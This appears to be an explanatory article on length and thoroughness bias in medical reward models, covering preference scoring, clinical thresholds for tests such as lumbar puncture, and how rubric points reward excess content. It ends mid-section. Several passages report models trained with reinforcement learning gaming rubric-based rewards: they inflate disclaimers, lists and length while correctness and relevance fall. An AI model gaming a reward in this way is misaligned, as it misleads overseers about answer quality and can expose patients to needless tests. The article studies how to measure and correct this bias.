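# Length and thoroughness bias in medical reward models: why long differentials and test lists score well, and how to measure and correct it

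## How a medical reward model learns to prefer longer answers

A reward model is an AI model that gives answers a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train another AI or to choose among its answers. In medicine, that other AI may advise patients or draft a doctor's assessment. To create the reward model's training data, a rater, ideally a clinician, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. The reward model learns from thousands of these pairs to predict which answer a rater would choose.

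If the raters whose choices train a reward model tend to prefer answers that are longer, or that name more diseases and recommend more tests, the model can learn the same preference. A medical AI trained on its scores will then write longer answers with more diseases and tests. Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher when the extra text adds nothing of value. Thoroughness bias is the tendency to score answers higher for covering more diagnoses, tests or warnings, whether or not the case warrants them. The two overlap, since longer lists take more words, but they need different corrections. Anyone can count words and adjust scores for length, but recognising a test the patient did not need takes clinical judgement, and unnecessary tests can do harm.

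### From preference pairs to a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers collect comparisons because people can often pick the better of two answers when they would struggle to write an ideal one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to give the chosen answer in each pair the higher number.

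The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. But each label records only which answer the rater preferred. If that answer was both more accurate and longer, a reward model that tracks accuracy and one that counts words fit the label equally well.

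These scores can influence a medical AI's answers in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the AI writes answers to practice questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists HuatuoGPT-o1 and ClinicalGPT-R1 among the medical models trained this way. In best-of-N selection, the AI writes N answers and the system returns the one that scores highest, without changing the AI itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with a score computed from the AI's own answer probabilities. The developers of MedFound used DPO to fit their medical model to expert preferences. The AI still learns any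 bias in the labels, because DPO trains on them directly.

### Two answers to one headache

A 32-year-old has had a tension-type headache (the common kind, a dull pressing pain) for three weeks, with a normal examination and no warning signs. Answer A uses 120 words to give the likely diagnosis, two alternatives and the signs that should bring the patient back, and it recommends no tests. Answer B uses 420 words to list 14 diagnoses and recommend an MRI scan, a 20-item blood panel and a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine to draw fluid), with a caveat on every line.

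Suppose A is the better answer, with a quality of 1.0 on the reward scale against 0.7 for B. Now let the reward include a length term worth 0.2 per 100 words:

r = quality + 0.2 × (words ÷ 100)

| Answer | Words | Quality | Length term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| B | 420 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.54 |

In this invented example, B leads by 0.30 and wins 57% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the length term, B trails by 0.30 and wins 43%. Because B is 300 words longer, any length term above 0.1 per 100 words outweighs its lower quality and puts it ahead. A developer reviewing the labels could easily mistake the 57-to-43 split for ordinary disagreement among raters.

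### How a slight lean in the labels grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the growth in answer length under reinforcement learning to the reward models. Developers of general language models had seen this growth since about 2020 and mostly attributed it to the training algorithm. The study used three datasets: answers to open questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange with labels derived from upvotes, and synthetic conversations. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, where longer answers were preferred least often.

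The reward model probably came to prefer longer answers because length is easy to learn. It never reached a confident prediction on most pairs. Its confident predictions tended to favor the longer answer, including most of those that were wrong.

Reinforcement learning then pushed answers toward the length the reward model favored. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. That estimate is rough because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. Answers from the model trained with the formula beat the starting model's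 in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people and may also have favored longer answers, so the near-tie may reflect the evaluation as much as the training.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on the AI company Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that scores rose with length. They treat length as a confounder because it correlates with an answer's content and also with its label, since annotators tend to prefer longer text. A reward model can therefore use length as a proxy for quality. Clinicians' choices between medical answers can show the same preference, which can be measured in their labels.

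Later work still finds this bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on data from the same Anthropic collection and split the test pairs by which answer was longer. A reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B matched the human label in 81% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but in only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. For a model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, so it did slightly worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer. Reward models can also favor surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured several such features, including verbosity, and found that on average they correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with those of people.

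However, length bias no longer always favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing incorrect answers with correct ones that were either concise (about 170 words) or drawn out (about 480). Length affected the scores of all five. An older model favoured the drawn-out versions. Several of the newest scored them lower, apparently because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity, and could score a concise wrong answer above a long right one. Penalising length is also a danger in medical models, because leaving out content that the case required can hurt a patient.

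### What selection does to the error

B's lead of 0.30 gives it a modest edge over A in a single comparison. Best-of-N selection always picks the highest-scoring answer, so B wins whenever both types are among the candidates. Suppose one in ten of the medical AI's answers to the headache question resembles B and the rest resemble A. Without selection, the patient gets a B-type answer 10% of the time. With the best of four, this rises to 34%, the chance that at least one of the four is a B-type answer. With the best of 16, it is 81%. Without the length term, A would score higher, and the best of 16 would almost never be a B-type answer.

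Reinforcement learning has much the same effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the AI produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the share of B-type answers rises from 10% to 69%, and with β at 0.05 it rises to 98%.

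Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They also analysed a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus an independent error. The gain from selection then splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error were the length term, and it varied as much as quality, half of every gain in score would come from length.

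Quality still improves in that simple case, but more slowly than the score. The headache example is worse because B's extra content lowers its quality, so the inferior answer gets the top score. How soon quality starts to fall depends partly on the labels. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which results got worse once N passed 16. The labels in that experiment had 25% noise, about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

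### Padding, warranted detail and excess content

One answer can be longer than another because it contains padding, warranted detail or excess content. Padding is text that adds no information, such as restating the question or giving the diagnosis twice. Warranted detail is information the case calls for, such as the return signs in answer A. Removing them would make the answer worse. Excess content is diagnoses, tests, treatments or warnings that the case does not warrant, such as the lumbar puncture in answer B.

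Research on length bias mostly deals with padding. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) lengthen or shorten answers by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences while keeping the meaning fixed. They diagnose length bias when a reward model favours a longer answer with worse content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on both padding and warranted detail. Some favoured the longer text regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges favoured it, with 88% to 100% accuracy. A preference for detail can be sound, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one.

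None of this helps much with answer B, which has hardly any padding. Each of its 14 diagnoses is a different disease, and each test would yield some new information. A reward model that ignored filler and scored only content would still have plenty to score in B. Whether those diagnoses and tests belong in the answer depends on the patient.

One of the three main forms of excess content in medical answers is the long differential. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and for headache that list has no natural end. A rater can find every entry defensible, even as the growing list makes it harder for the patient to tell which conditions are likely.

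Answers also get longer when they recommend every available test, where a doctor would pick the ones whose results could change the plan. Laboratories usually set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so a healthy patient who has 20 independent blood tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result, which someone then has to follow up. Some tests can also cause harm directly, such as a headache after a lumbar puncture.

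When an answer attaches a warning to every line, the warning that matters gets lost among the rest. Reward models do not favour every kind of caveat. Fein and colleagues put an admission of uncertainty before correct answers and found that the reward models' accuracy in picking them dropped by an average of 22.6%. A reward model might therefore reward a long list of warnings but penalise a candid "I'm not entirely sure".

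Some of the clearest medical evidence comes from rubric-based rewards, where an AI judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, each worth points. These rewards do not come from preference pairs, but many of the criteria are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by mentioning something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science rubrics. The models improved mainly on completeness and presence-based criteria, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fell. Even when a strong model checked the criteria during training, AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

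*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined what a medical rubric rewards when its points are simply added up, by changing one thing at a time in answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3 and deleting the key advice by −0.9, both no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Under such a reward, the lumbar puncture in answer B would not lower that answer's score.

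Training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on summed rubric points made its answers four times as long. Its coverage of rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge scored both. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, which suggests that length alone did not cause the drop.

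## Deciding how many diagnoses and tests an answer should contain

Only answer B recommends a lumbar puncture for the headache patient. A rater can't mark the puncture as excess content, or its absence as an omission, until someone decides whether this patient should have one. One way to decide, from clinical decision theory, is to compare the good an action does if the patient has the disease with the harm it does if not, weighting each by its probability.

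### When to treat

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat and has no further test to order. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the net harm of treating a patient who does not, with B and H on the same scale. On average, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)H. The gain equals the loss when

p = H / (H + B)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this treatment threshold in 1975. When the probability of disease is above the threshold, treatment does more good than harm on average. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is 40 times the harm, the threshold is 1/41, or 2.4%. A doctor can therefore be right to treat a disease that the patient probably does not have.

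The formula assumes that p and B are separate quantities. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out that these quantities overlap when the "disease" is the event the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The calculation then counts the clot twice. For these cases, they treat the diagnosis as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the event, equal to the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. A drug with a harm of 2% that prevents 80% of clots is worth taking if the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%.

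### When to test

A test can help with this decision only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two more thresholds from this idea. The derivation uses three more quantities: sensitivity (Se), the share of people with the disease who test positive; specificity (Sp), the share of people without it who test negative; and T, the harm and cost of the test itself.

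Below the treatment threshold, a doctor with no test would leave the patient untreated. Testing leads to treatment for those who test positive. That gains p × Se × B from patients with the disease, loses (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H from healthy patients with a false positive, and costs T for everyone. The gain covers the losses once p reaches the testing threshold:

p(low) = ((1 − Sp)H + T) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

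Above the treatment threshold, the doctor would treat without a test. Testing now spares healthy patients who test negative, which gains (1 − p) × Sp × H. But it withholds treatment from patients whose disease the test misses, which loses p(1 − Se)B, and it still costs T. Testing stops being worthwhile at the test-treatment threshold:

p(high) = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

Böttcher and Felder (2025) give equivalent formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* and note that the range between the two thresholds shrinks as a test becomes more expensive or more harmful.

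For lumbar puncture the range is already narrow. Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, applied the method to a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden, severe headache and often kills. The "treatment" in their analysis is angiography, a scan of the blood vessels that comes before any repair. They set its harm at 0.02, the benefit of immediate diagnosis at 0.8 and the risk of a lumbar puncture at 0.01. Counting red cells in the spinal fluid had a pooled sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88%. With those inputs,

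p(low) = (0.12 × 0.02 + 0.01) / (0.12 × 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.8) = 2.0%

p(high) = (0.88 × 0.02 − 0.01) / (0.88 × 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.8) = 3.6%

Below 2.0% the patient is better off without the puncture, and above 3.6% the doctor should go straight to angiography. Changing only the risk of the puncture moves both limits:

| Risk of the puncture (T) | Range in which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% to 8.4% |
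| 0.005 | 1.2% to 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% to 3.6% |
| 0.0125 or more | none |

These figures apply to emergency patients with an acute headache whose CT scan found no bleed. Such bleeds cause only about 1% of acute headaches. Nothing in the 32-year-old's history or examination suggests one, so the probability must be well below 1%, and the puncture in answer B is excess content as a test for a bleed. A puncture can also detect meningitis or raised pressure. Each would need its own calculation, but the same history and examination make them unlikely too.

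A different test for the same disease can have a much lower threshold. CT is more accurate than lumbar puncture, and Carpenter and colleagues assigned it half the risk and found it worthwhile even when the probability of disease was as low as about 1%. A rater therefore has to judge each recommended test separately, even when several are for the same condition.

### What an unneeded test costs

Answer B's 20-item blood panel has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a healthy patient, though it looks harmless compared with a needle in the spine. Halving the panel would only cut that chance to 40%. The chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n independent tests that each flag 5% of healthy people. Related blood tests tend to give false alarms together, which lowers the chance somewhat but does not change the average of one false alarm per healthy patient for 20 tests.

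A positive result is also less likely to be correct when the disease is rare. Suppose a disease is present in 0.5% of patients and a test for it has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 20,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, as do 1,990 of the 19,900 without it. About 5% of the positive results (95 of 2,085) are therefore correct. If the treatment threshold were 10%, a positive result would still leave the patient below it, so the test could not change the decision. A negative result would reassure the patient a little by lowering the probability from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,600.

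Scans also pick up things that nobody was looking for. In *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI*, Tobe, Tu and colleagues (2024) report incidental findings in 54.9% of 1,107 adults who had a brain scan for research. Findings called for a referral in 7.1% of the adults and an urgent referral in 1.0%. The adults' average age was 45, and minor findings become more common with age, so a 32-year-old would have fewer of them. The adult referral rate may also be somewhat high for a 32-year-old, since the rate in children was only 1.6%. If one in 1,000 patients like the one in the example had a tumour that an MRI would reveal, scanning all 1,000 would find that tumour and, at the adult average, also send about 70 people to a specialist.

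Tobe and colleagues note that people with minor findings often seek more consultations and scans. Repeat scans do not always resolve the question, since radiologists reported an earlier finding again only 75% of the time when participants returned within a year. An incidental aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) can lead to more serious interventions, and between 1% and 2% of people have one in the brain. Carpenter and colleagues describe a study in which 103 headache patients had angiography after a negative CT and lumbar puncture. Two aneurysms were found, but nobody could establish whether either had caused the headache. A surgeon may still advise an operation in such a case.

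*Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (2026) describes a similar cascade of biopsies, exploratory surgery and anxiety after scans that happen to show a possible tumour. In its cohort, 72% of patients went home directly from the emergency department, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. The study estimates that 15% to 20% of cases could be overdiagnosis, meaning a finding that would never have harmed the patient. This estimate is based on guideline thresholds, not patient follow-up, so it is a rough guide to how many patients the cascade would hurt.

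### What a missed diagnosis costs

Missed and late diagnoses also cause serious harm. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because a doctor missed a dangerous disease or diagnosed it late, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. More conservative assumptions give 549,000. They multiplied the number of new cases of each disease by published rates of error and harm, then extrapolated to diseases they had not studied. They did not count harm from overtesting, so we cannot tell from this figure whether American doctors test too much or too little overall.

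Studies of individual patients also find frequent errors. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), reviewers found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%). The error harmed 43 of the 52, five of them seriously. Infections and cardiovascular disease accounted for more than half the errors.

Lumbar puncture can find bleeds around the brain that a CT scan misses. An audit in the UK and Ireland, *Multicentre study of the role of lumbar puncture in the diagnosis of spontaneous subarachnoid haemorrhage* (2025), collected 10,187 confirmed bleeds. Lumbar puncture identified 717 of them (7%) after CT had missed them, and an aneurysm caused 213 of those. Yet in the studies that Carpenter and colleagues reviewed, fewer than one in 100 punctures after a negative CT found a true bleed. Both results can hold because the audit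 started from patients who had a bleed, while the other studies started from patients who had a puncture. A rater who remembers only the bleeds that CT missed will want a lumbar puncture in every headache answer.

These harms do not by themselves justify longer lists. Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute 39% of the serious harm to just five diseases: stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer. An answer can guard against much of this harm by covering the few dangerous diseases that fit the patient's symptoms, and adding ten harmless conditions would not help.

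### Which diagnoses and warnings to include

A rare condition can belong on a short list if missing it would be disastrous. In the treatment formula, a larger benefit lowers the threshold, so when the benefit is 400 times the harm, the threshold is 0.25%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that inferred doctors' treatment thresholds from their decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. The threshold was a probability of about 75% for a stable outpatient who might have tuberculosis of the lungs, but close to zero for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis.

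Mentioning a diagnosis is less of a burden than testing for it, so some conditions should be mentioned but not tested for. Even a mention should affect what someone does. A diagnosis belongs on the list if it is likely, or if it is dangerous enough that even a small chance of it should affect what the doctor asks, examines or tells the patient to watch for. If the headache patient were 72, giant cell arteritis would belong on the list, because this inflammation of the arteries can cause blindness, steroids can prevent that, and a blood test helps detect it. It almost never occurs before 50, so listing it for a 32-year-old would add unnecessary length.

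The right number of diagnoses depends on the case and the reader. A long differential is right when a case is obscure, because once the common explanations have failed, the remaining probability is spread over many conditions and no short list covers much of it. It is also right when the user asks for one, as a doctor might when brainstorming possibilities they hadn't considered. A long list suits a specialist, who can discard 12 of 14 entries in seconds, better than a worried patient, who may look up all of them. Even when a long differential is right, each test still has to pass its own threshold before the answer recommends it.

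The same reasoning separates useful warnings from blanket disclaimers. Doctors express the strength of a clinical sign as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of disease. Carpenter and colleagues found that a stiff neck on examination has a likelihood ratio of 6.6 for a bleed around the brain. That raises a probability of 1% to about 6%, enough to change what a doctor should do. Advice to seek care at once for a sudden severe headache, a stiff neck, confusion or weakness on one side gives the patient something to act on. It also lets the doctor hold off on tests, because the patient will return if the symptoms change.

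The advice "This could be serious, so consult a professional if you are concerned" applies equally to patients with and without a dangerous disease, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the probability of disease. Statements of uncertainty can be useful when they are specific. Readers can judge how far to trust a conclusion from "A normal examination makes a tumour unlikely but does not exclude one", but not from a sentence about the limits of AI repeated on every line.

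### Ranking tests by the information they add

Several tests may pass their thresholds at the start, and the result of the first can make the others unnecessary. Active test selection deals with this by choosing one test at a time. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, built a system called ACTMED that uses a language model for the purpose. The model first estimates the probability of disease from what is known about the patient. For each available test it then simulates plausible results and estimates the probability again after each one. ACTMED measures how far a result would move the probability, from p to q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

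KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The average over the simulated results is the test's expected information. The system divides this by a cost term, recommends the test with the highest ratio, adds the real result to the record and repeats the process. It stops when no remaining test is likely to change the probability by at least a set minimum.

A test's expected information depends heavily on how likely the patient is to have the disease. The test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity adds 0.43 on this scale when that probability is 50%, but only 0.01 when it is 0.5%.

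A test's value also depends on which tests have already been done. In one hepatitis C case, the liver enzyme AST ranked first, with a score of 0.316. ALT, another liver enzyme, scored 0.172 and also looked well worth measuring. Once the AST result was known, ALT's score fell to 0.014, and none of the nine remaining tests scored above 0.028. Ordering the whole panel at once would mean paying for all ten tests, even though most of the information comes from the first.

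With a limit of three tests per patient, ACTMED diagnosed hepatitis C and diabetes more accurately than the same language model did when given every test result. When ACTMED used GPT-4o and the strictest stopping rule, it averaged between 1.0 and 2.3 tests per patient, depending on the disease. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of its decisions reasonable. The evidence is still limited to about 1,000 patients and to yes-or-no questions about one disease at a time.

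A test can also be informative without benefiting the patient. The experiments treated every test as equally burdensome, so a lumbar puncture would have counted the same as a blood test. The stopping rule measures confidence by how far the probability is from 50%, whatever the disease. For a bleed around the brain, the treatment threshold calculated above is 2.4%, so a system that stopped testing at 5% would stop too early. A developer can use expected information to rank the tests, but should use the thresholds to decide whether a test belongs in the answer.

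### Where clinicians will disagree

Informed clinicians can still arrive at different thresholds. *Is a Lumbar Puncture Required to Rule Out Atraumatic Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2021) sets the testing threshold for lumbar puncture at 1.0%, half of what the inputs above give. It also estimates that a patient whose CT is normal more than six hours after the headache began has about a 1.0% probability of a bleed. Because these figures are about equal, doctors could reasonably do the puncture or skip it, and the review recommends deciding together with the patient. The patient's values matter because, in the version of the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive, the treatment threshold doubles for a patient who gives the harm of treatment twice the usual weight.

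Clinicians' intuitive treatment thresholds can also be far from calculated ones. For tuberculosis of the lungs, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated thresholds of around 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about a death their treatment caused than about one it failed to prevent. The formulas leave out this regret, and whether they should is debatable. Either way, a rater who relies on intuition may apply a threshold ten times higher than one who calculates it.

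Telling an AI judge how serious each kind of error is may not be enough to make it score accordingly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify diabetes risk and told them how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They tried three wordings with each model, and only two of the 12 combinations responded correctly to the size of the difference both when missed cases were worse and when false alarms were. The models date from 2024 and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so newer judges may do better, but a developer would have to check.

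The practical course is to set a standard for each case before anyone reads the answers, listing items as required, optional or excess. The NOHARM benchmark of medical AI advice likewise relies on clinicians' judgements of which actions a case calls for. An item is required if omitting it would be wrong under any reasonable estimate of the probabilities and stakes, and excess if including it would be wrong under any such estimate. All other items are optional and should not affect the label. For the 32-year-old, the signs that should prompt seeking care are required, and the lumbar puncture is excess whether its threshold is 1% or 2%. A lumbar puncture after a normal late CT in a patient with a sudden severe headache would be optional.

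## Scoring omitted and excess content on the clinician's rating form

After clinicians sort a case's content into required, optional and excess, the rating form must assign points to each category. Many forms deduct points for omitting required content but not for adding excess content. On these forms, a longer list can raise an answer's score but never lower it.

### What an extra item earns

Suppose a form gives five points for each required item. The medical AI cannot see the form, so every doubtful item it adds is a guess. Adding a diagnosis with a 10% chance of matching a required item gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average. Ten such guesses gain an average of five points, as much as one item that was certain to match. Deducting five points for a missing item has the same effect as awarding five for including it, because an answer with the item still scores five points more than the same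 answer without it.

Now suppose the form also deducts two points for each item the case does not warrant. The guess gains five points 10% of the time and loses two points 90% of the time, so on average it earns

0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3

Ten guesses now lose 13 points. More generally, let q be the chance that an item matches a criterion, w the points for a match and d the deduction for an unwarranted item. A guess breaks even when qw = (1 − q)d, which gives

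d = qw / (1 − q)

With a 10% chance of a match worth five points, the break-even deduction is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56 points. The table shows how quickly this deduction rises with the chance of a match.

| Chance of matching a five-point criterion | Average gain, no deduction | Average gain, two-point deduction | Break-even deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | −1.65 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.50 | −1.30 | 0.56 |
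| 30% | 1.50 | 0.10 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |

A deduction can also be too large. With a five-point deduction, an item with a 40% chance of being required loses a point on average. Training would then discourage the AI from mentioning it, even if leaving it out could hurt the patient.

Solving the same equation for q, the chance that the clinicians listed an item as required, gives d / (d + w). Adding the item raises the expected score only when q is above this threshold, which is 29% for a two-point deduction and a five-point reward, and zero if there is no deduction. The formula has the same form as the treatment threshold, H / (H + B), with the deduction d in place of harm and the reward w in place of benefit. The chance that an item is required is separate from the chance that the patient has the disease, because clinicians may well require a test for a disease that only 5%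 of such patients have.

Optional items neither gain nor lose points, so the deduction for excess items must be larger to discourage guessing. If an item has a 10% chance of being required, a 50% chance of being excess and a 40% chance of being optional, guessing breaks even at a deduction of one point (0.1 × 5 = 0.5 × 1).

### How published rubrics divide their points

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, a collection of AI-generated rubrics. They classified the physician-written criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, the same way. The percentages are shares of total points.

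| What the criterion checks | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| A list | Gives at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A specific statement | Explains why blood thins in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a professional | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Style | Uses plain language | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
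| Correctness | Contains no false medical statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| A constraint | Does not invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. Even the absence-based shares overstate how much these rubrics penalise excess content. Correctness criteria penalise false statements, and constraints penalise specific content that the answer should not contain. One HealthBench constraint, for example, penalises the factual error of listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. An answer that accurately describes a lumbar puncture and recommends it to a patient who does not need one could pass every criterion, unless one of them ruled it out. Some developers now penalise longer answers in their HealthBench evaluations, but that adjustment is based on length and does not distinguish needless tests from useful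 advice.

To find out whether a form penalises excess content, a developer has to read each criterion and check whether adding unneeded content could make an answer lose points on it. Counting the criteria with negative points is not enough, because these can also penalise an answer for being too short. For example, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives negative points to "pitfalls", which its instructions to the AI judge define as mistakes or omissions.

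The meaning of a score also depends on how the form handles negative criteria. HealthBench subtracts points when an answer does something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a version that awards points for avoiding it, which raised the same untrained model's score from 0.21 to 0.47. A blank answer would earn every avoidance point under that version but earns nothing under subtraction, so subtraction is easier to interpret on a clinician's form.

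Automatic refinement can increase a rubric's bias toward longer answers. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for details the current rubric fails to check and writes a new criterion for each. These details include caveats, edge cases, safety issues and follow-up steps, and a broad one may be split into several criteria. The procedure skips vague, irrelevant and redundant details, but each criterion it adds gives a longer answer another chance to earn points.

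An AI trained on such a rubric learns to earn the easiest points. After reinforcement learning on the RubricHub criteria, the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' main medical analysis earned 60% of the safety-disclaimer points, up from 26%, the largest rise of any category. Its share of the constraint points fell from 59% to 53%. For a given question, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria showed no such correlation.

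HealthBench's better-balanced rubric also agreed more often with an overall judgement. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, judges using HealthBench's criteria chose the same winner as judges without a rubric in 58.5% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RubricHub. The two sets have different questions and authors, so the balance of points may explain only part of the gap.

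### Why clinicians may lean the same way

Raters can object to an omission more easily than to excess content. "It never mentioned meningitis" is a complete objection that a colleague can check in seconds. To object to the eleventh diagnosis on a list, a rater has to argue that this particular patient does not need it, and then do the same for the twelfth. In a preference pair, the rater can also see from the longer answer exactly what the shorter one lacks, and the shorter one usually includes no reason for leaving it out.

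An extra test also makes the answer look careful on the rating form, and the rater doesn't have to deal with the consequences. In a clinic, someone would have to book the MRI, explain any incidental finding and see the patient again.

Legal risk may also affect ratings. A patient whose tumour was missed has an obvious reason to complain, but one who had an unnecessary scan with a normal result may never learn that it wasn't needed. Clinicians who have spent years practising defensive medicine, ordering tests or referrals mainly to guard against complaints and lawsuits, may bring that habit to the rating form even though their scores carry no legal risk. Clinicians also differ in how comfortable they are leaving a small probability uninvestigated. Those who dislike uncertainty may find a long list reassuring, and one or two such raters could shift the labels on a small panel.

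These reasons apply mainly to diagnoses and tests. With treatment, clinicians can instead hold back, like the doctors who would not treat tuberculosis until its probability was far above the calculated threshold. A form should therefore record excess tests and excess treatments separately, since the same panel may be lenient about one and strict about the other.

How strongly a given panel leans is unknown until someone measures it. Clinicians don't seem especially good at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. Any lean would therefore come from how heavily clinicians penalise the omissions they notice, or from a comparison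 that points the omission out to them.

### NOHARM and the case for a heavier omission penalty

Clinicians who penalize omissions more heavily may be right to do so. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI advice could harm patients and found that most severe errors were omissions.

The researchers based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 options. Three physicians then rated each option from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm.

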